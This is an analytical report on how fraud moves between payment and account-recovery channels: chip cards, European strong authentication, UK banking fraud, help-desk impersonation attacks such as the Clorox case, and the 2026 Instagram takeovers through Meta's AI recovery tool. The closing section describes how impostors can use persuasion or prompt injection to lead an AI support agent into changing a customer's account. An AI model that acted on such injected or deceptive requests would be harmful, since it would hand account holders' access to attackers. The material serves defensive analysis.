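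The rise in fraud with stolen cards may also reflect movement between channels. US rules require every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, and the network that handles a payment determines whether the customer needs a PIN. A thief without the PIN can use a stolen card only where no one asks for it. Comparing networks that require a PIN with those that don't is useful because both groups went through the same switch in the same years. However, they handle different kinds of purchases, so the PIN may not explain the whole gap in fraud between them.

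Fuel stations allow a closer comparison because their pumps and shops are on the same site. The card networks applied the liability rule to pumps several years later than to shops. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by 46% in a year inside stations whose shops had chip terminals, and rose by 36% at pumps without them. The figures come from Visa's own transactions in 2017 and 2018, and Visa published them to persuade station owners to upgrade. Visa gave percentages without amounts, so the figures can't show how much fraud moved from the shops to the pumps, or how much came to the pumps from other retailers.

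Independent evidence supports this. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, studied chargebacks, which are disputed payments that a card issuer takes back from the merchant. After October 2015, chargebacks for in-person fraud should have risen at shops simply because the shops had become liable, but they also rose at fuel stations, where the rule had not changed. Hayashi and her co-authors suggest that fraudsters were probably working harder to exploit the stripe before it disappeared.

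Figures for all US cards, including credit cards, are closer to the pattern in other countries. King reports that in-person fraud fell from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from 15.5 to 18.7. These figures cover only one year, so they don't show whether remote fraud was already rising, as it was on debit cards. Total losses rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, slightly more slowly than spending. If fraud moved from in-person to remote payments that year, the move offset most of the savings from chips.

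### Strong customer authentication in Europe

Strong customer authentication is the EU's legal term for MFA on payments. For remote payments, the rules also tie the customer's approval to a particular amount and payee, so a code for one payment can't approve another. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It puts total payment fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, and the fraud rate at a steady 0.2 basis points.

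Card payments give the clearest evidence for requiring strong authentication. Within the area, the fraud rate in 2024 was twice as high for card payments without strong authentication as for those with it. The card fraud rate was 17 times the domestic rate when the payee's payment company was outside the area, where European law doesn't require strong authentication.

That factor of 17 probably overstates what authentication achieves. Among payments to companies outside the area, those without strong authentication had about three times the fraud rate of those with it. If all of these payments had used it and become as safe as those that already did, their fraud rate would still have been about six times the domestic rate (17 divided by 3). Something else makes these payments riskier, and the EBA and ECB suggest that poor cooperation between payment companies in different countries may be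 part of the reason.

The exemptions are the part of the European system most like an organization with uneven channels. A bank may skip strong authentication for small payments, for regular payments that the customer approved once, for payees on the customer's trusted list, or when its software rates a payment low-risk. Card orders by phone or post fall outside the requirement, so a customer might need two proofs on a shop's website and none when reading the same card number to its staff. The EBA and ECB found that exempt remote card payments generally had fraud rates above the 3.3 basis points for cards overall, and suggest that fraudsters may be adapting by targeting common exemptions.

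But the overall rate includes payments in shops, which are much safer. The rate for all remote card payments was 9.1 basis points in 2024. It was 8 or 9 for payments that banks had exempted as low-risk, 2 or 3 for those to trusted payees, 13 or 14 for regular payments, and 10 or 11 for small ones. Some exemptions are therefore riskier than the average remote payment, but not by as much as the comparison with all cards implies. None of these rates rose steadily between 2022 and 2024. They should have if fraudsters had gradually been finding the gaps, but fraudsters may have found the gaps before 2022, when the figures begin.

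Comparing payments with and without strong authentication can also mislead, because banks decide which payments to exempt. Bank transfers have a higher fraud rate when the customer has passed strong authentication. Banks exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments through secure corporate systems, which thieves have little chance of exploiting, so the transfers they check are riskier to begin with.

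Fraudsters can also deceive the customer who has to pass the check. Fraud that relied on deceiving payers made up 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The total grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, so this type of fraud rose from roughly €1.3 billion to nearly €1.9 billion, while other transfer fraud stayed around €0.7 billion. The increase was therefore mostly additional fraud, with little sign that fraudsters were giving up other methods. EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent, but that new measures are needed against the deception of payers.

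Deceiving a payer takes more work than using a stolen card number, but it pays more. Bank of Italy figures for the second half of 2025, reported by Il Sole 24 Ore (2026), include 457,000 card frauds worth €36.5 million and 31,900 bank transfer frauds worth €88.7 million. The average was about €80 per card fraud and €2,800 per transfer fraud.

### Internet, telephone and mobile banking in the UK

UK Finance separates unauthorised bank fraud, in which a criminal gets into an account and moves the money, from authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal tricks the customer into sending it. Its figures for unauthorised fraud cover three channels, and for authorised fraud it records which channel the customer used to send the money.

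| Channel | Unauthorised cases, 2021 | Unauthorised cases, 2025 | Unauthorised losses, 2021 | Unauthorised losses, 2025 | Sent by deceived customers, 2021 | Sent by deceived customers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet banking | 72,557 | 9,562 | £158.3m | £52.6m | £329.1m | £218.5m |
| Telephone banking | 4,623 | 2,904 | £15.5m | £7.9m | £24.4m | £20.3m |
| Mobile banking | 11,270 | 25,180 | £25.8m | £43.9m | £173.2m | £301.8m |
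| Branch | not in this series | not in this series | not in this series | not in this series | £56.6m | £35.8m |
| Total | 88,450 | 37,646 | £199.5m | £104.4m | £583.2m | £576.4m |

Even if every extra mobile case came from criminals moving from the website to the app, the increase would match only 22% of the fall in internet banking cases and 17% of the fall in internet banking losses. The comparison also depends on the starting year, because internet banking fraud peaked in 2021 during the pandemic. Measured from 2019, mobile cases rose by more than internet cases fell, and mobile losses rose by about half as much as internet losses fell.

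Customers were changing channels too. UK Finance says mobile fraud has tracked the growth in mobile banking, and it expects less internet banking fraud as fewer people use the website. The last two columns of the table allow a rough check. Customers tricked into making a payment use their usual channel, so these payments partly reflect ordinary habits. Between 2021 and 2025, deceived customers sent 74% more through mobile banking, and unauthorised mobile losses rose by 70%. Mobile fraud therefore grew about as fast as one would expect from customers' habits alone.

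In internet banking, by contrast, unauthorised losses fell by 67%, while the amount deceived customers sent fell by 34%. Changing habits might account for half of the drop in unauthorised losses. The rest could be due to better security, criminals giving up, or criminals moving to methods not recorded under any of these three channels.

The timing of losses doesn't fit well with the most obvious shift, from unauthorised fraud in the three banking channels to tricking customers into paying. Between 2021 and 2023, unauthorised losses in those channels fell by about £48 million. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which customers are deceived into paying, also fell, by more than £120 million, from £583.2 million to £459.7 million. Between 2023 and 2025, unauthorised losses fell by another £47 million, while authorised push payment losses rose by £117 million to £576.4 million. Whether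 criminals appear to have moved therefore depends on which period is examined.

Within authorised push payment fraud, the mix of scams changed in a way that looks more like displacement. Losses from scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, such as a fake invoice or a call from someone posing as the bank, fell from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal, for an investment or a holiday rental that doesn't exist, rose by nearly the same amount, from £299 million to £437 million. UK Finance points out that banks can stop some redirected payments by checking the payee's name, but that this doesn't help when the victim believes in the payee. However, both kinds of scam fell between 2021 and 2023. Victims of investment scams can also take years to realise what has happened, so some losses recorded in 2025 come from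 scams that began earlier.

Telephone banking fraud in 2025 was the lowest on record in both cases and losses, according to UK Finance. This is evidence against the common assumption that the phone line is generally the weakest channel because a person can be talked into things. UK Finance credits voice biometrics, software that compares a caller's voice with a stored sample of the customer's, and the declining use of telephone banking. The effects of the two are hard to separate. Telephone fraud cases fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025, while the number of payments that deceived customers made by phone fell by 42%, so lower use could explain the whole drop in cases. Losses stayed between about £15 million and £18 million a year from 2020 to 2024 and then halved in 2025, but a single year's fall is weak evidence of a trend.

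These figures also record where the money left the account, which may not be where the attacker first got in. If a caller persuaded staff to reset a customer's online password and then moved the money through the website, the loss would count as internet banking fraud. The contact-centre fraud that Ginovsky describes often followed a similar path. A record low for telephone banking shows that few criminals complete a theft by phone, but phone staff may still be giving callers information or access that helps them steal through another channel.

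One-time codes have a similar weakness. UK card issuers recorded 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, the most ever, and UK Finance says criminals often obtain the codes by deceiving customers. But the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance partly credits to the codes.

### Who bears the losses

Losses may also shift between parties, which affects who has a reason to fix a channel. In the European figures for 2024, customers bore about 38% of losses from card fraud and 85% of losses from bank transfers. The EBA and ECB suspect that some payment companies treat any payment that passed strong authentication as authorised by the customer. A customer tricked into approving a payment may then have to bear the loss, so the check that protects them from card thieves can also weaken their claim for a refund. Banks and other payment companies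 covered more than 80% of card losses in Ireland, while customers often bore over 70% in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania.

In the US, merchants generally pay for remote fraud unless the customer has passed an extra check called 3D Secure, which shifts the loss to the card issuer. Hayashi found that issuers' losses from remote debit fraud on the big networks stayed at about 4 basis points from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' losses rose from 10.0 to 13.4. An issuer that looked only at its own losses would have seen no problem in the remote channel. The 2015 rule had a similar effect in shops. By 2021, in-person fraud on these networks cost merchants 7.9 basis points and issuers 4.3, even though the total had gone up. Cardholders' losses also rose, to 2.5 basis points, and Hayashi could not establish why.

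Victims may still be better off when fraud moves online. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) finds that out-of-pocket costs for US victims of identity theft fell between 2014 and 2016, around the time chip cards arrived. The paper attributes this to banks refunding remote fraud more easily, because the customer still has the card, and location data can show that someone else made the purchase. But costs fell in every category of identity theft the paper tracks, so chip cards are unlikely to be the only cause.

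Since October 2024, British regulators have required banks to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. In the first year, banks returned 88% of the losses the rules covered. Victims got back £354.3 million in 2025, or 61% of all losses from this fraud. UK Finance argues that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud, and that the online platforms and phone companies where most scams begin should pay a share. It represents the banks that pay now, but Varian's argument supports part of its claim, because a platform that bears none of the losses has little reason to make its own channel safer.

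### How much fraud moves

Measuring displacement properly requires tracking the channel that became harder to attack, the channel attackers might move to, and a third channel that the change didn't affect. Without the third, it is hard to distinguish movement between channels from a general rise or fall in fraud. Few payment studies track even two of these channels.

*The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023), a Bank of Italy paper, comes closest to a causal study. It used panel data, which follow the same units over time, to assess how strong customer authentication affected the security of remote payments. An earlier Bank of Italy paper, *Payment card fraud* (Ardizzi, Bonifacio and Painelli), found that online card fraud rates in Italy and Europe had been falling since 2016, before strong authentication was required. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore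 overstate the effect of the requirement. Cologgi's test also concerns the payments that the rule protected, so it does not show what fraudsters did next.

In UK banking figures, at most roughly a sixth to a half of the fall in internet banking fraud losses reappeared as mobile banking losses, depending on the starting year. Customers' own move to the app probably explains most of that. In the US, remote debit fraud grew no faster after chip cards were introduced than before. These results fit Guerette and Bowers's finding that crime prevention usually moves less crime than it stops. They don't support the idea that security measures only move a fixed amount of fraud between channels.

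In the strongest cases of movement, criminals could use the same stolen data in nearly the same way at another place that still accepted it. Australian fraudsters took copied cards to cash machines, American fraudsters used them at fuel pumps, and British fraudsters used them in countries without chip terminals. Switching from counterfeit cards to online purchases takes more adjustment because the thief needs somewhere to have the goods delivered, and switching from account takeover to investment scams requires different skills. Larch Bank asks the same three questions about Ruth Hale by phone and by chat. An attacker who already has the answers could switch between the two as easily as a counterfeiter moves from a shop to a fuel pump, so Larch should expect more movement between them than the payment averages suggest.

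## Help-desk calls that get round login security

Larch Bank's employees also lose their phones. When they can't log in, they call the bank's IT help desk, where a worker can issue a new password and register a new device for MFA. The help desk is a human channel for account recovery, much like the customer phone line, but it recovers staff accounts, which give access to the bank's internal systems. An attacker who gets into one of those accounts may not need to impersonate Ruth Hale.

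### How a reset undoes strong login

Suppose Larch gives each employee a security key, a small device that holds a passkey, and Daniel Moss on the payments team leaves his in a hotel. He calls the help desk, where a worker asks for his staff number and manager's name, then registers a new key. The login page now accepts whoever holds the new key, because the cryptography proves that someone has the registered key but not that the right person registered it. An impostor who called in Daniel's name and passed the same check could therefore log in to his account.

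A staff account is usually worth more to a criminal than a customer's. Many employers use single sign-on, in which one login opens email, shared documents and most other software an employee uses, so one reset can give a criminal access to all of it. A criminal who can extort a whole company can afford to prepare. In the earlier Larch example, calls to the customer phone line had to succeed 3% of the time to break even. If access to the bank's network were worth $1 million and one well-prepared call cost $1,000, the criminal would break even with one success in 1,000 calls. Herley argues that costly attacks need unusually valuable victims, and companies fit that description better than most bank customers do.

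*Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and the contractors who run their help desks. Agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK also signed it. The original version described criminals who posed as IT staff to get passwords and codes from employees. A July 2025 update added criminals who pose as employees to get resets from the help desk.

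These attacks have four stages. The criminals first learn enough to pass for a particular employee, using social media, leaked data and earlier calls. Next, one of them calls the help desk, posing as that employee, and asks for a reset. The help desk then moves the employee's MFA to a device the criminals control. Finally, the criminals use the account to reach other systems, where they steal data or encrypt it and demand a ransom. The early calls resemble those Ginovsky described at banks' contact centres.

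Once inside, members of the group often search the company's email and chat for signs that anyone has noticed them, and they frequently join the conference calls where staff discuss the response. A help desk that confirms a request by messaging the employee on the company's chat system may therefore get its answer from the attacker.

The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant MFA, such as passkeys, and continued training on deceptive calls. Passkeys protect well against criminals who pose as IT staff, because an employee can't read a passkey aloud. They help much less when a criminal poses as an employee and asks for a reset, because the help desk can register the criminal's passkey as easily as the employee's. The recommendations don't include a standard for what a help desk should check before a reset.

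The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued an alert about criminals who have relied increasingly on phone calls since mid-2025. It advises organizations to restrict multi-factor authentication (MFA) resets and device registration, monitor them closely, and require extra verification and approval. It also lists signs of abuse to look for in logs, such as resets approved outside the normal procedure and new devices that suddenly appear on accounts with broad privileges.

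### Clorox v. Cognizant

A lawsuit over an August 2023 attack on Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, has produced an unusually detailed public account of such calls. Cognizant, an IT services company, had run Clorox's help desk for over a decade by then, and Clorox sued it in a California court in July 2025. The details of the calls come from The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, which draws on the court documents. They are Clorox's allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

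Clorox's written procedure, updated in January 2023, required help-desk workers to use MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the workers had to ask for the name of the employee's manager and the account username. They also had to email the employee and the manager about the reset.

On 11 August 2023, a caller claiming to be a Clorox employee asked a help-desk worker for a new password for Okta, a single sign-on service. The worker asked the caller to connect to the company's virtual private network, an encrypted connection into its systems. The caller had no password for that either, so the worker reset both. The caller then reported trouble with Microsoft's multi-factor authentication, and the worker reset that too.

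In two more calls that day, the help desk reset the Microsoft MFA and the Okta login again. It also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. Clorox says nobody verified the caller at any point or sent the emails.

The attacker used this access to study Clorox and identify a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker got the help desk to reset MFA on that employee's account, which had broad network privileges. Clorox noticed the intrusion after three hours, but by then it had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

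Clorox estimates its damages at $380 million and is also seeking punitive damages. It says it spent $49 million on repairs and lost hundreds of millions in business. Sales volume fell by 6% in the six months after the attack. Insurers have since paid the company $100 million.

By this account, the help desk made at least eight changes to two accounts over five calls and refused no requests. Even if workers had followed the procedure on only half of all calls, independently each time, all five would have succeeded about 3% of the time. This calculation is rough, because one worker may have answered several of the calls, and Clorox had no reason to tell the court about any impostors the help desk turned away.

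Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it had performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The company also said it was shocking that a business of Clorox's size had such inept defences. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) notes that the complaint includes only three partial transcripts. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, told Carrier Management (2025) that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts. Reynolds also said that if the callers only had to ask, the help desk had been negligent and the calls hardly counted as social engineering.

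TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that the judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 and let most of the suit proceed. There seems to have been no later ruling as of early December 2026.

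*Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, by the law firm Hunton, discusses what appears to be the same ruling. The 2013 contract capped the damages Cognizant could owe and excluded indirect losses, but the cap had exceptions for gross negligence and for obligations concerning data. The court treated the handling of passwords and MFA as a critical security function, important enough to support a claim of gross negligence, and declined to strike out the $380 million claim. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claim.

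The contract illustrates the incentive problem that Varian analysed. Cognizant's workers made the identity checks, but the cap left Clorox with most of the cost of a bad check. If the exception for gross negligence holds, part of that cost shifts back to Cognizant. Hunton's lawyers expect rulings like this to give customers leverage in negotiations, and think that leverage could drive settlements more than whether the cap is eventually enforceable.

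Clorox had a single written policy, but by the company's account the help desk didn't apply it. The policy was an instruction to workers, and the reset tools evidently worked whether or not anyone followed it, so in practice the person on the phone decided the procedure. In Mat Honan's case, by contrast, the policy itself seems to have been weak.

Clorox's fallback for when MyID was unavailable was also weak, because it relied on a manager's name and a username. Both are easy to find for anyone who has read a few work profiles or received an email from the company. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider searches business websites and social media for this kind of information. A prepared caller might have passed even if the help desk had followed the procedure exactly. Retraining the workers would fix the failure that Clorox alleges, but it would not fix this weakness in the procedure.

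### Marks & Spencer and Co-op

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), told MPs in July 2025 that attackers had got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party (transcript in House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *UK economic security*, 2025). He said they had posed as a particular person and had that person's details, rather than simply asking someone to change a password. Norman didn't mention a help desk, though his remark about passwords suggests one was involved. M&S noticed the intruders two days later and estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance.

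M&S had tripled its security staff to 80 over two or three years and doubled its security spending. Norman pointed out that 50,000 people work on the company's systems and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. A help desk adds to this risk because an attacker who fools one worker with the power to reset any account can get into all of them. But it also makes defence easier, since a company can change the procedure for a few dozen help-desk workers much faster than the habits of 50,000 people.

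Co-op, another British retailer, gave evidence on the same day. According to an unofficial summary by Beyond the Vote, criminals impersonated a colleague and reset an account there too, but Co-op detected them within minutes, restricted the account and kept them from deploying ransomware. Co-op's separation of its systems also helped, according to the summary. M&S had a mix of old and new systems, and Norman said the connections between them made it harder to stop an intruder from moving from one to another.

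The comparison gives some support to Cognizant's complaint about Clorox, since a company's internal defences affect how much damage follows from one bad reset. But the two retailers had different systems, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference came from faster detection. Norman also believed that Co-op had shut down its own systems even more radically than M&S. Clorox noticed its intruder within three hours, far sooner than M&S, and still had to stop production.

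### What Mandiant's figures measure

Lawsuits and parliamentary hearings cover famous attacks, so they are a poor guide to how common help-desk attacks are. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of them, by voice phishing in 11%, by taking over access from an earlier intrusion in 10%, and by email phishing in 6%.

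Exploits have been the most common way in for six years in a row, and voice phishing has risen to second place. Kutscher writes that email phishing declined as automated controls improved, and that attackers turned to phone calls instead. If so, they moved from a channel that software now guards fairly well to one where a person decides.

The claim is plausible, but a channel's share of intrusions can rise even when its number of cases does not. Suppose a firm investigates 100 intrusions, of which 20 began by email and 10 by phone. If 15 of the email cases disappear and nothing else changes, the phone's share rises from 10% to about 12%. Kutscher describes the rise in voice phishing as a significant surge, so this effect is unlikely to explain all of it, but yearly case counts would be better evidence than percentages.

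The category also includes more than help-desk attacks. The Center for Internet Security's *Vishing*, written for American state and local governments, distinguishes callers who impersonate employees to the help desk from those who impersonate IT staff to employees. In many of the incidents it covers, the attackers posed as IT staff over Microsoft Teams.

*IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes a recent campaign of this sort that the security company Arctic Wolf investigated. The callers claimed to be internal IT staff and sent their targets, mostly directors, vice presidents and other executives, to fake login pages. The real help desk was not involved, so a better reset procedure would not have stopped the campaign. Mandiant's 11% includes both kinds of call. Some of the 10% that began with an earlier break-in may also go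 back to a phone call that Mandiant counted elsewhere.

Even if every voice phishing case had involved a help desk, software flaws would still have been about three times as common. The sample covers organizations that hired Mandiant after an intrusion, nearly a third of which were technology or finance companies. It leaves out small firms that could not afford an outside investigator and calls that an alert worker turned away. The figures therefore don't measure how often a help-desk call succeeds, which is the probability that matters most to both attackers and companies.

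### Cloned voices

Criminals have used software that can imitate a particular person's voice. *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) describes a December 2025 FBI alert about people who had been impersonating senior American officials since at least 2023. They sent AI-generated voice messages and texts to people including the officials' relatives and acquaintances, moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, and asked for things like copies of personal documents or a wire transfer.

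Those victims may have known the official's voice. A help-desk worker at a large company has usually never heard the caller before, so a close imitation of an employee's voice adds little. If Clorox's account is right, its attacker didn't need one, because nobody checked anything. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures.

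A cloned voice would help an attacker more where a procedure relies on a manager recognising a colleague's voice, or where software compares the caller's voice with a stored sample, as at some telephone banks. Even if it doesn't imitate anyone in particular, cheap synthetic speech could also make these calls far more profitable, as automated calling did in the Larch example.

Training staff to recognise cloned voices is a weak defence, even if they become fairly good at it. Suppose Larch's help desk receives 10,000 calls, four of them from impostors using cloned voices. Pindrop reported the same rate of fraudulent calls for its clients' contact centres. If staff recognise three of the four impostors and wrongly suspect one honest caller in 20, they will suspect about 500 honest colleagues and three impostors. Because more than 99% of their suspicions will be wrong, staff will probably learn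 to ignore them. Suspicion is useful only if staff have another way to check the caller, and a help desk that has one could use it on every caller.

### Training and call-backs

Official advice on these attacks nearly always includes training. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for example, wants employees to learn that genuine IT staff should not ask for passwords or MFA codes. Arctic Wolf advises companies to train help-desk workers to spot deceptive calls. Training is reasonable because a worker who has never heard of these attacks is presumably easier to fool, and it costs little compared with what Clorox says it lost. It is harder to argue that training is enough.

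Clorox says its service-desk manager met the managers of Cognizant's team every week to go over rules and updates. If so, the contractor was getting the instructions, and workers still reset the accounts without asking who was calling. This is one disputed case, and it shows only that regular instruction can fail to affect how workers handle calls. It doesn't show how many impostors the same help desk stopped in other weeks.

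Impostors can also offset the effect of training by calling repeatedly. If training halved the 8% success rate assumed earlier for impostors' calls, the chance that at least one of five independent calls succeeds would fall from 34% to 18%. Over 20 calls, the chance would still be 56%, down from 81%. Training works much better alongside a shared record of failed attempts.

Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organizations, describes an August 2026 attack on ReliaQuest, a security company, in *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026). Attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used voice phishing and a fake login page to obtain login details and an approval of the MFA prompt, and briefly got into the identity dashboard. They got no further because ReliaQuest's access controls also required a trusted device. Health-ISAC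 reports no unauthorised access to internal applications or customer environments.

If people at a security company can fall for such a call, training is unlikely to make a shoe retailer's staff immune. The device check stopped the attackers without anyone having to recognise the deception. It would not have helped if the attackers had persuaded a help desk to register their device as trusted, so registering devices needs as much care as resetting passwords.

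A required call-back relies less on a worker's judgement, because the worker has to make it whoever the caller seems to be. The Canadian alert recommends this kind of "out-of-band" verification, so called because it uses a different route from the request, but gives no figures on how many attacks it prevents. The Clorox attacker had to persuade the help desk to change the phone number for login codes, which suggests that the attacker did not control the employee's phone. A call-back before the first reset might well have stopped the attack.

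If a company uses the same phone number for logins and call-backs, an attacker who gets the help desk to change an employee's number could then receive later call-backs. Criminals can also persuade a phone company to transfer an employee's number to a SIM card they hold, which the FBI and CISA list among Scattered Spider's methods. The attacker then receives even the first call-back. A change of phone number therefore needs a stronger check than a call to either the old number or the new one.

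If Daniel really has lost his phone as well as his key, he can't answer a call-back, so the help desk needs another check that is no easier for an impostor to pass. It could ask Daniel's manager to approve the reset, using contact details from the staff directory and not from the caller. An impostor would then have to deceive two people. If each were fooled 8% of the time, independently, one attempt would succeed 0.64% of the time and at least one of five attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. These rates would be higher if the manager approved requests without speaking to Daniel, as busy managers tend to do.

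Whether workers make the call-back may depend on how the company builds its tools. Clorox's procedure was also compulsory, and according to the complaint workers skipped it on every call. Larch could set up its reset tool to stay locked until the worker enters a short code. The tool would send the code to the manager, who would read it to the worker only after talking to Daniel. Even a hurried worker who sympathized with an impostor would then have no way to carry out the reset.

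## AI support agents that can change accounts

A help-desk worker resets Daniel Moss's account through a software tool, so an impostor's success depends on both the worker and what the tool requires before it runs. An AI support agent puts a language model in the worker's place. An impostor can get Larch Bank's chat agent to change Ruth Hale's recovery email by manipulating the model, or because the tool lacks a check it should have.

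### How a chat message becomes an account change

Each time a visitor writes, Larch's software sends the model one long text containing the bank's instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the results of any earlier tool calls. The model usually responds with a reply to the visitor, but it can also respond with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and fills in its fields, such as a customer number and a new email address. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

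The model can reach customer records only through tools, and can do only what those tools allow. Each tool has only the information that the call and the surrounding software supply. When Ruth is logged in to the bank's app, the software can take her customer number from the login, so nothing she types can lead the agent to someone else's account. On the public website, where nobody has logged in, the model fills in the number from what the visitor has typed.

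This arrangement can fail through persuasion, prompt injection or a missing check. Persuasion is ordinary social engineering, in which a false story leads the model to take an action it shouldn't. An impostor claims to be Ruth, answers two of the three questions and makes an excuse for the third, and the model accepts it. The software has worked as Larch designed it, because the bank let the model decide, much as it lets phone staff decide.

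In prompt injection, an attacker gives the agent a false instruction rather than a false fact. The bank's instructions and the visitor's messages reach the model as parts of the same text. Labels mark which part is which, and developers train models to respect them, but nothing enforces the labels the way a login page enforces a password. The model may therefore follow text that it should treat only as data. The visitor may type that text, or it may be in something the agent reads, such as an email or an uploaded document. In the second case, the visitor may be honest and the attacker someone else.

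A missing check is a fault in the tool or the code around it. The model may follow its instructions exactly while the tool changes an account it should have left alone. Making the model more sceptical does little to fix this. A tool that requires proof also limits the damage from persuasion and injection. If Larch's tool sends reset links only to the address on file, an impostor who convinces the model still doesn't receive the link.

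### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced AI support that could reset passwords for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that people who lost access previously had no human support, and the chatbot was meant to help them.

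Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It describes an AI-assisted recovery tool for people locked out of Instagram. A user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to an email address, and the system should have refused if that address didn't match the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path, it sent the link anyway, even to addresses that had never been linked to the account. Whoever opened the link could choose a new password. NIST does not accept access to an email address of the requester's choosing as proof for account recovery.

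The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. That averages about 460 accounts a day over 44 days. The flaw may be older, since Quartz (2026) reports that people were discussing it on Telegram as early as March.

The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound. Meta counted users whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no MFA, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. In its letter about the 37 people affected in Nebraska, Meta wrote that some of the logins may have come from the owners themselves, and SecurityWeek applies this to the whole total. An owner who had lost access to their old mailbox would naturally have asked for a reset link to be sent to a new one, and the bug would have let them back in.

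*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives a larger number, citing internal Meta documents that the *New York Times* saw. The attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and hackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. MFA may explain much of the difference. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, attackers could request resets on accounts with MFA but could not take them over.

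The hackers who published the method also said that it failed on every account with MFA. According to Krebs on Security (2026), even codes sent by text message, the weakest kind of MFA Instagram offers, would probably have blocked it. MFA protected these accounts because the faulty path replaced only the password. At Clorox, the company says, the help desk also reset the MFA, so MFA offered no protection.

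Some of the attackers wanted usernames to sell. Krebs on Security reports that they took short names with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. The attack on Mat Honan also targeted a username, but it was less commercial. Others posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of a senior US Space Force official. Similar messages appeared on the dormant Obama White House account, but Meta disputes that hackers used this method to get into it, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

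Meta didn't explain in its letter how it discovered the flaw. On the day of the discovery, instructions for exploiting it were spreading through several Telegram channels, and well-known accounts were defaced that weekend. It seems likely that the publicity alerted Meta and that attackers who kept quiet had about six weeks to use the flaw. In the records, each theft would have looked much like a successful recovery unless someone compared the address that received the link with the one on file.

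Meta disabled the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made every potentially affected account pass a security check. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person. The Decoder describes a manual review process for people who formally dispute a stolen account, but locked-out owners apparently could not easily find it. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that reinstating her account took 5 to 10 minutes, but most victims probably lacked her experience and contacts.

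Complaints about Meta's support predate the chatbot. In an earlier letter published by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, 41 attorneys general urged Meta to deal with account takeovers because users who couldn't get help from the company were turning to them. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced action over the Instagram breach.

### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

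Most press reports said attackers had tricked a Meta chatbot, and experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack prompt injection. In its letter, Meta says the support tool "functioned as intended" and blames a separate code path. A Meta spokesperson told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, includes both versions, reporting that hackers tricked the chatbot and quoting Meta's letter.

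In both versions, attackers asked the chatbot for something they had no right to, and the system gave it to them. The versions differ on which part of the system should have refused. The Decoder reports that the safeguard was missing from the interface path that the AI could call, which matches Meta's account of the fault. The published videos also show a short, plain request instead of an elaborate deception. Both points suggest a missing check more than persuasion or injection.

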